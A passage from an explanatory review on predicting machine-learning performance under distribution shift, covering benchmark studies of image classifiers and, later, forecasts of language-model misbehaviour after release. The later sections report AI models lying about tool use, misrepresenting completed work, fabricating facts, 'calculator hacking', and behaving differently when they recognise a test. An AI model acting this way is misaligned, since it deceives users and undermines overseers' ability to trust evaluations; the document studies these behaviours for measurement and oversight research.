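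There are also far fewer examples at this level. To measure how often a predictor misses the true accuracy by more than five percentage points, we can count each labeled past shift that we kept out of training as one test. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 such shifts let us estimate the failure rate only to within 25 percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within five points takes about 740 shifts. If measuring accuracy on each shift requires 1,000 labels, we need about 740,000 labels in total, and the estimate applies to the next shift only if that shift comes from the same population as the past ones.

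Artificial shifts are easy to generate in large numbers, which can make this margin small. With 3,000 of them, it would be 2.5 points, but the result would apply to the process that generated the alterations, not to the shifts that users encounter. Deng and Zheng had thousands of altered datasets to learn from but only five unaltered real ones for testing.

A more flexible predictor does not avoid the problem, because it can fit the same past shifts in more ways that give different predictions for a new kind of shift.

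*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) makes a similar objection to agents that learn how to adapt to new tasks. A fully learned adaptation procedure is not guaranteed to improve performance outside its training tasks, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the new task is. A performance predictor can't use gradient descent this way because it has no target labels to provide feedback.

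### Do future shifts resemble past ones?

Supporters of learned predictors can reply that shifts are not arbitrary. A company that has installed the same classifier in 50 hospitals has some reason to expect the next hospital to be like the others. The predictor then has to work only on familiar kinds of shift, a much weaker requirement than working on all shifts.

The experiments support this reply when the resemblance is close. When Pham and colleagues reduced the share of the test models' architectures that also appeared in the reference pool from at least 75% to below 25%, MetaEvaluator's average error rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points. Reducing the coverage of the training shifts to a quarter or less raised the error to 6.8 points. These errors are still lower than those of the alternatives in the main comparison, so the predictor had learned something that carried over. Similarly, when Guillory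 and colleagues fitted their regression to natural shifts instead of artificial ones, DoC's error on ImageNet-A fell substantially, from 38.9 to 29.3 points, but the estimate was still of little use.

Collecting a wider variety of past shifts may not help unless some of them resemble the next one. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) studied classifiers that detect earthquakes in short recordings of ground movement. They created 243 simulated tasks by varying the source of the vibrations and the structure of the ground, and held out 102 tasks unlike the rest for testing. They compared choosing training tasks at random with choosing them to be as varied as possible. Choosing varied tasks lowered accuracy on the held-out simulated tasks, because it put more weight on training tasks unlike them. It raised accuracy on recordings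 of real earthquakes, because it put more weight on training tasks similar to those recordings.

This evidence is indirect because Myren and colleagues measured how well classifiers adapted with a few labelled examples, not how accurately their performance could be predicted. But it bears on how to choose past shifts. For example, a hospital network may learn more from ten earlier hospitals than from thousands of artificially blurred scans.

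The user still has to judge whether the next shift is similar enough to the past ones. Deng and Zheng suggest using out-of-distribution detection to reject unfamiliar datasets. This could catch a target whose description is far from all the past ones, but it would not catch concept shift on familiar-looking inputs. Even measuring similarity between inputs is difficult. Myren and colleagues measured it by comparing the internal features of trained networks and found the real earthquakes moderately similar to the simulated ones, but the classifiers adapted to the real earthquakes more slowly than that result suggested.

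## Where do these predictions fail for deep networks, and why?

Methods that rank deep networks well on artificially corrupted images often fail on photographs from new places and on subgroups where a spurious correlation no longer holds. In the worst cases, they rank the networks in nearly the reverse of the true order. Prediction is also hard because networks from different training runs can have the same source accuracy but behave differently on the target.

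### Ten methods on 29 datasets

For ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues collected 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. On each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between each of ten prediction methods' scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7. Some earlier papers had compared only models with the same architecture, and most of their correlations were above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mixed architectures, which makes the test harder but closer to the choice a user faces.

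The table shows the four methods with the best overall results, and how many of the ten were effective.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Stability | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 9 |
| New backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.929 | 9 |
| Strongly corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.790 | 4 |
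| New wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.540 | 0 |
| New wildlife cameras (TerraInc) | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | −0.513 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.883 | −0.194 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | −0.786 | 1 |

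Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Switching methods does not reliably help, because the only method effective on Waterbirds, the difference of confidences, had a correlation of −0.752 on CheXpert.

The tenth method on CIFAR-10-C, Meta-Distribution Energy, had a correlation of −0.832. Its score usually falls as accuracy rises, so its correlation was negative on 23 of the 29 datasets. With the sign reversed, it ranked models well on the corrupted images, but Yu and colleagues averaged its correlation with the others without reversing the sign. Reversing it would raise the average correlation on CIFAR-10-C from 0.746 to 0.912 and lower it on CheXpert from −0.248 to −0.355, so the published averages understate the difference between these datasets.

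These figures measure only how well a method ranks models. Stability had a correlation of 0.818 on ImageNet-A, even though its accuracy estimates there were far off in Ng and colleagues' tests. The overall correlation can be a poor guide even for choosing a model. On ImageNet-A, a method based on the size of the network's outputs had an overall correlation of only about 0.4, yet nine of its top 11 models were among the true top 11. On one part of NICO++, ATC had an overall correlation of 0.952 but only 0.455 among the ten models it ranked highest.

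### How a ranking gets reversed

COTT assumes that label frequencies don't change, but in the last three datasets of the table every target image has the same label. Suppose a quarter of the source birds are waterbirds, and the target contains only waterbirds. A model that confidently classifies every target bird as a waterbird makes no mistakes, but COTT estimates its error at 75% because it assumes that three quarters of the birds are landbirds. Another model classifies only a quarter of them as waterbirds, so its true error is 75%. Its predictions match the source proportions, so COTT estimates its error at 0% and ranks it above the first model.

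Agreement may have failed on the tissue slides for a different reason. Two networks that give every slide the same label always agree, but they are right only about half the time. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on only 82% of slides. Baek and colleagues had found a poor fit between source and target agreement on these slides, which was a warning that the prediction might fail.

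Some of the extreme correlations may be partly due to the small number of distinct models. For each of the three subgroup datasets, Yu and colleagues trained 30 networks, one for each combination of two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds. If networks that differ only in their seed behave alike, the correlation depends mainly on the order of six groups, so a strong positive or negative correlation is more likely to arise by chance. The CelebA target also has only 180 images, so the measured accuracies are uncertain by up to about 4 points.

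### Testing possible causes

Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on subgroups mainly to spurious correlations. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the training images show mostly blond women and dark-haired men. Networks learn to associate blond hair with women, so they often confidently classify blond men as not blond. A network that relies more on this association can be more confident and more often wrong, so a method that uses confidence may rank it too high.

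As a control, they predicted performance separately for each of the seven categories in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each of these subgroups also contains a single label, but has no strong spurious correlation. Averaged across five methods that do not need a mix of labels, the correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category. The same five methods averaged 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert.

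A single-label target is therefore not enough to make these five methods fail. The control does not fully isolate spurious correlations, because PACS also differs from the other datasets in its images and its type of shift. A stricter test would vary the strength of the spurious correlation within one dataset. The control also excluded COTT, whose failure on single-label targets follows from its assumption about label frequencies.

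Stronger shifts made prediction harder in one test, where stability ranked models less well as image corruption became more severe. But strength alone does not explain the results. NICO++ and ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual positions, also involve strong shifts, yet nine methods were effective on NICO++ and five on ObjectNet. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because its new backgrounds change the inputs much more than the relation between inputs and labels.

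They tested other possible causes on PACS:

- Architecture: most methods ranked networks less well when the networks used a larger design, ViT-B/16, instead of ResNet-50. ATC was the exception.
- Pretraining: ATC, stability and COTT worked best on networks that started from CLIP and worst on networks pretrained with class labels. Agreement worked best with class-label pretraining.
- Training method: four methods designed to make networks more robust raised the average correlation from 0.553 to between 0.569 and 0.620.

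Yu and colleagues think pretraining without class labels may make networks less overconfident, which would help methods that use confidence. But ranking does not always require good calibration. Agreement had a higher correlation on microscope images of cells (0.979) than on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects (0.926), even though calibration was much worse on the cells.

### Equal on the source, different on the target

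*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. These models may behave very differently on target data, and source accuracy does not show which kind the procedure has returned.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and 5% in the second.

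Underspecification differs from a case where the wrong solution is the most accurate one on the source data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information missing from the image, in which case the model that is most accurate on the source data has to use them, and every good training run will have the same defect. With underspecification, some runs may find a solution that works on the target while others do not.

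To test this on deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
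| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation made the spread in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies more than 20 times as large, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was at most weakly related to its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pretraining on far more data did not remove the problem. Copies with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, the spread in accuracy was small, but pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with about 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

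Underspecification limits how well source tests can predict a single network's accuracy, but it does not explain most of the drop in accuracy. On pixelated images, the accuracy of a single ResNet-50 copy typically differed from the average across copies by about 2 points, while that average fell by 56 points.

Some variation between copies is luck in which test images they get right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated this luck from real differences by subtracting the variation that independent errors would produce. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the remaining standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 points on sketches. On CIFAR-10, networks that did unusually well on half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. Choosing the best of many fully trained copies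 by their source score would therefore gain almost nothing, even though the copies may differ on the target.

The problem has since appeared in a speech model built on a language model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The copy that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. All six started from identical weights, so the differences arose during training, for example from the order of the data. Three copies of a model four times as large differed by 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

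Larger and more varied training data reduced the seed's effect on accuracy gaps between groups of speakers, but did not remove it. Longer training did not reduce it. Researchers can measure this variation only by training several copies, and comparisons of models often ignore it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that a recent framework for checking such comparisons in medical imaging omits this variation.

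### A field test in two mines

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to locate a person underground from a smartphone's measurements of the Earth's magnetic field. Ore and other features of a mine distort the field slightly, so each stretch of tunnel has its own pattern. For each of 112 combinations of settings, they compared testing on a random split of the recordings with testing on a phone or person absent from training.

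Precision here is the share of predictions of a given location that were right, averaged over all locations. Median precision was 0.992 with the random split, 0.797 with a new phone and 0.532 with a new person on a new phone. In comparisons of networks with matching settings, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person on a new phone.

Besides distribution shift, overlap between the input windows contributed to the gap. Each input was a window of up to 700 consecutive measurements, and neighbouring windows could share 699 of them. A random split puts near-copies of the test windows into the training set, so it can overstate precision even for the same person and phone. Because the test data are then not independent of the training data, the guarantee for an ordinary held-out test does not apply.

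The random split also failed to predict which combinations of settings would work best with a new phone or a new person. Its rank correlation with the results was 0.33 for the new phone and 0.30 for the new person, but these values were positive only because of 16 combinations that failed in every test. Without those, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 combinations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so networks that scored higher on the random split tended to do worse with a new phone or person. The new-phone and new-person results had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and 0.82 without the failed combinations.

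The choice of inputs was one reason. In the second mine, adding the phone's tilt to the three components of the magnetic field raised precision by 0.010 on the random split but lowered it by 0.202 with a new phone and 0.174 with a new person. Tilt depends partly on how someone carries the phone, so it may have been a spurious feature.

Platte and colleagues returned to the first mine 34 months later with a newer phone and a person whose recordings they had not used for training. Median precision for the best set of inputs fell from 0.656 to 0.187, but the second score counted as zero the 53 of 95 original locations that were no longer part of the test. On the remaining 42, precision was 0.422, far above the 0.024 expected from guessing. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from counting the missing locations as zero.

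The study included only two people per mine, so it cannot show how much performance varies between people. It does support testing a model on data that differ from the training data in the same way as the target data will. This requires some labelled data from other phones or people, and the developer has to know what is likely to change.

### Missing information or missing theory?

These predictions may fail because the available data do not determine the target error, in which case no method can calculate it without further assumptions. Or the data may be sufficient, but researchers may be unable to calculate the error from them because they do not understand well enough what networks learn.

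Missing information better explains the failures when the target contains new kinds of input, such as slides from a hospital with different staining. This is the identification problem again, which a better theory of networks would not solve.

It explains the failures on CelebA less well. The training images do include some blond men, and "blond" means the same for them. If we could recognise this subgroup in the source data, we could estimate the network's error on it from the existing labels, although the estimate might be imprecise because there are few examples. The source data therefore contain some of the necessary information, but methods that combine all source images into one threshold or average do not use it.

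Underspecification involves both problems. We cannot tell from source accuracy which solution a network has found, but we also have its weights, and we can run it on target inputs once they arrive. We lack a theory that connects the weights to behaviour on new data. D'Amour and colleagues derived one for networks with a fixed, random first layer. They showed that a small shift can triple the error of one network while hardly affecting another with the same source error. Networks that learn their features are harder to analyse, and Jordan writes that the reason their accuracy varies more under shift is unknown.

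Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a network's internal workings can provide some information about its behavior on unseen data that source accuracy does not. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on source data, but on strings with equal numbers of each bracket and incorrect nesting, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

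Li and colleagues then looked at the networks' attention, which controls how much each part of the input influences the output. In some networks, attention on source strings tracked where the nesting rule was broken, and these networks usually followed the rule on the new strings. This pattern helped predict the networks' behaviour even when it did not cause it. Removing one version of the pattern made networks follow the nesting rule more often.

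A few networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although they could not have used this shortcut on source data, where it gives many wrong answers. We therefore cannot always predict a network's behavior on the target from its answers on source data.

This approach would be harder to apply to large networks. Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance and could compare hundreds of networks, and they expect useful patterns to be harder to find outside such artificial tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes detecting failures on new data as a significant challenge for current methods of studying networks' internals.

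Even if we understood a network completely, we could not always predict its error. If we know that a network only checks whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, we can predict that it will accept "))((". That answer is wrong if the labels also require correct nesting, but the training data fit both rules, so we cannot tell from them which one the labels follow.

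## Can the behaviour of language models after release be predicted?

Developers can often forecast, to within a factor of two, how frequently a new language model will misbehave in ordinary conversations. They do this by running it on recent conversations that users had with the previous model. Forecasts of scores on new tasks are much rougher, and test results can mislead when a model recognises a test and behaves differently.

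### What changes with language models

An image classifier usually has a fixed list of labels and a training set that its developers can describe. A large language model learns from a vast collection of text that its developers often do not disclose, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a question is new to it. Most messages also have no single right reply, so someone has to decide what counts as an error. Developers usually pick a type of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, and have another language model (a "grader") check each response for it. The risk is then the share of responses that contain the misbehaviour.

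Before a language model is released, there are no target inputs because nobody has talked to it yet, though labels are easy to get with a grader. Classifiers had the opposite problem, with plenty of unlabelled target inputs but no labels.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use conversations with the previous model as a substitute. They work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and their method has five steps:

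1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have a grader count each kind. Its share of the responses is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

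Let m(h) be the probability that the new model misbehaves after a conversation h. The forecast averages m(h) over old conversations, while the true rate averages it over new ones. The same model writes the responses in both cases, so if the replay is realistic, m(h) stays the same and only the inputs change. Covariate shift was an untestable assumption about the labels for classifiers, but here it depends on how faithfully engineers reproduce the conditions of real use, which they can check. Underspecification is not a problem either, because the developers test the model they plan to release.

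Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as lying about the results of a web search. They based the forecasts on GPT-5.2 conversations from December 2025 and January 2026, and compared the forecasts with two weeks of GPT-5.4 conversations in March. They improved the replay after GPT-5.4's release, but finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

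### How good were the forecasts?

Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

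| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low.

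Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would predict better than the previous model's rates. The results did not support it. Replay was better for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mainly because of two categories, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Replay beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, developers do not know before release which categories will change, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the old rates look poor.

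Replay did much better than OpenAI's ordinary safety evaluations, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These evaluations cover nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate for one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction.

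Difficult prompts can mislead because developers may fix the failures these prompts provoke but not others. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the difficult prompts, which implied a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in real use. The actual rate was 11.4, and replay had predicted 12.0. Replay gave a better estimate than the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

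### Changed traffic or an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the replay differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

forecast/actual rate = (replay on old conversations/replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations/actual rate).

The first factor measures the change in conversations, and the second measures the realism of the replay. For example, if the rate is 10 on old conversations, 20 on the model's own conversations and 60 in real use, the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 2 and the replay for a factor of 3, so the forecast is 6 times too low. The two factors can also partly cancel.

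The largest errors came mostly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software from the real product to generate responses. They have since fixed this.

Behaviour is harder to predict when a model uses tools. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and the results depend on the state of other systems at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that developers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model, given a real and a simulated record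 and asked to pick the real one, chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

### What replay leaves untested

Replaying recent conversations keeps the shift small because most of what people ask resembles what they asked the month before. A random sample also includes ordinary uses that no test designer would have thought of. More recent conversations might work even better, because the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of that variation.

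Predictions were less accurate with older conversations, where the shift is larger. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The replay still identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, which is rare in WildChat. The post gives the difference as 37 times, which is hard to reconcile with its average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, including those six.

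Replaying old conversations does not cover uses that begin only with the new model. If a model becomes good enough to manage someone's finances, people may start asking it to, but the old conversations will contain few such requests, which is the problem of support again. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

Sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, however severe it is. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests to look for such failures.

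The forecasts for ChatGPT also left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who do not share their data for improving models. Each replay covered a single response, although replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve results in early experiments. The grader may also miss some misbehaviour, especially if the model's written reasoning does not reveal its intentions. The same grader is used for both the replays and the real conversations, so a forecast can match the measured rate even when both are too low.

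The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later replay showed that the audit would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer problems.

### Predicting scores on new tasks

Replay needs earlier conversations of the same kind, which someone using a language model for a new task may not have. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) studied 316 such tasks from 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and travel. Each model received a description of one person or case, without labelled examples, and had to give the probability of some outcome, such as diabetes. The four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are now old.

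A model's success at predicting one column of a table was a poor guide to its success at predicting another. In many tables, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was above 0.9 for one column and below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, for another. Differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in its AUROC, partly because some columns are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a decision-tree model trained on labelled data, differences between tables accounted for 53% of the variation in this ratio. The model is therefore better at some subjects than others, but its average AUROC on a table's other columns still did not predict its AUROC on the column of interest.

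The models' outputs on unlabelled data were more informative. The best simple predictor was the standard deviation of the probabilities that a model gave to different people, which explained 60% of the variation in AUROC between tables for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. The standard deviation is close to 0 when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, which is a common failure, and 0.4 when it gives half the people a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation was at least 0.4, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 over all tasks.

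A wide spread in a model's probabilities can show that it is separating people into groups, but not that it ranks those groups in the correct order. For example, replacing every probability p with 1 − p leaves the standard deviation unchanged but turns an AUROC of 0.84 into 0.16. Models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were even worse predictors of performance. These ratings were somewhat related to GPT-4o's results but almost unrelated to those of the smaller models.

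Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied whether scores can be predicted before a benchmark exists. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote a description of each test that left out its name and results, and had other language models predict the score from the description. GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on a scale of 100. Predicting the average score every time would have given an error of 21 to 23 points. In a small trial, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points on average.

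GPT-5 might have remembered some of the published results, so Park and colleagues also had it predict 79 results from papers that had just appeared. Its average error was again 15.0 points, or 14.1 when it could search the web, so memory does not explain its success. But 15 points is a large error. If the score is an accuracy, writing about eight test questions and running the model on them would give a similar average error. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder, especially when the actual scores were far apart. Its largest errors were often on tasks with several dependent steps, where small mistakes can add up.

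### Do agents' rankings carry over?

Companies often choose an agent by its rank on a public benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) argues that benchmark rankings should come with a measure of how well they hold up on new tasks. It cites the Exgentic comparison, which tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks (*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, 2026). The rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

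Patel and colleagues also cite a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For planning the work, Patel and colleagues give a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two rankings, while *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) gives 0.62. For carrying out the work, both give −0.13, so the public ranking did not help predict the hidden ranking of these entries. There were only 13 of them, however, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.45.

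Model rankings carry over better from one benchmark to another when the tasks are alike. Rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, correlated only moderately (0.44 to 0.67) with rankings on three general tests of reasoning and chart reading. Results on its spatial planning tasks correlated at 0.895 with results on a separate benchmark in which 12 of the same models acted in a simulated physical world.

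Prediction may not depend only on subject matter. Sheahan and Carroll compared 11 models' rates of misbehaviour on WildChat with their scores on Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates high-stakes situations. The rank correlation was 0.973, even though WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. They are unsure whether ordinary conversations reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures.

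Language models' scores are harder to predict than their ranks, as with image classifiers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) predicted results on eight benchmarks from a selection of their tasks. The rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every test. But the predictions went from explaining 90% of the variation in scores to 65% when the software around the model changed, and to 54% in another test.

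### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. For every kind of ordinary evaluation, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

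Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of the effect on behaviour. Take one set of tasks and present it in two ways, once looking like a test and once looking like real use. For any behaviour, such as lying, the evaluation differential is

ED = (rate when the tasks look like a test) − (rate when they look like real use).

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If ED is −20 percentage points, the model passes the test, but its rate in real use is 25%, which is above the developer's limit.

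Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that ED cannot be calculated from an average score. If half the tasks look like tests, a model that misbehaves in all of those and none of the others has an average misbehaviour rate of 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves in half of each kind. ED is 100 points for the first model and 0 for the second. Ordinary evaluations cannot measure ED either, because nearly all their tasks look like tests and so they measure only one of the two rates.

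If we count whatever makes an input look like a test as part of the input, the move from testing to release is a covariate shift in which the source and target barely overlap, so reweighting helps little. How much harm the shift does depends on how the model reacts to the difference, so the same shift can be harmless for one model and serious for another.

Some conclusions hold even when the differential is large. A model that does something dangerous in a test is able to do it. Claims about how often it will do so are weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit can be reversed, as in the example. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied these distinctions to published incidents and made no new measurements. The clearest evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. When they suppressed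 a model's reasoning about being tested, it took more covert actions.

Measuring ED requires tasks that look like real use, which replay can provide. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. But this result may not hold for models that are better at distinguishing tests from real use. According to Transformer, a publication on AI, Apollo found higher rates of test recognition in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence of whether the model was aligned.

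### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model that knows when it lacks an answer can limit the damage of a shift by declining to respond. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measure this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. They work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which reports a "hallucination rate" defined as

wrong answers/(wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

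The rate is therefore how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a fully correct one. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly and have rates of 10% and 60%. The first gives wrong answers to 4% of all questions and the second to 24%. On a harder subject where each answers only 30% correctly, wrong answers rise to 7% and 42% if the rates stay the same.

At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Models have since improved considerably. In late 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination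 rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore roughly 57%.

The lowest rates were 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Knowing more facts and recognising what one does not know are evidently different abilities. Scores on the benchmark's public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, so its results carry over almost perfectly to new questions of the same kind. But this comparison involved no distribution shift, so it does not show whether a model's guessing rate would stay the same outside the benchmark's 42 topics.

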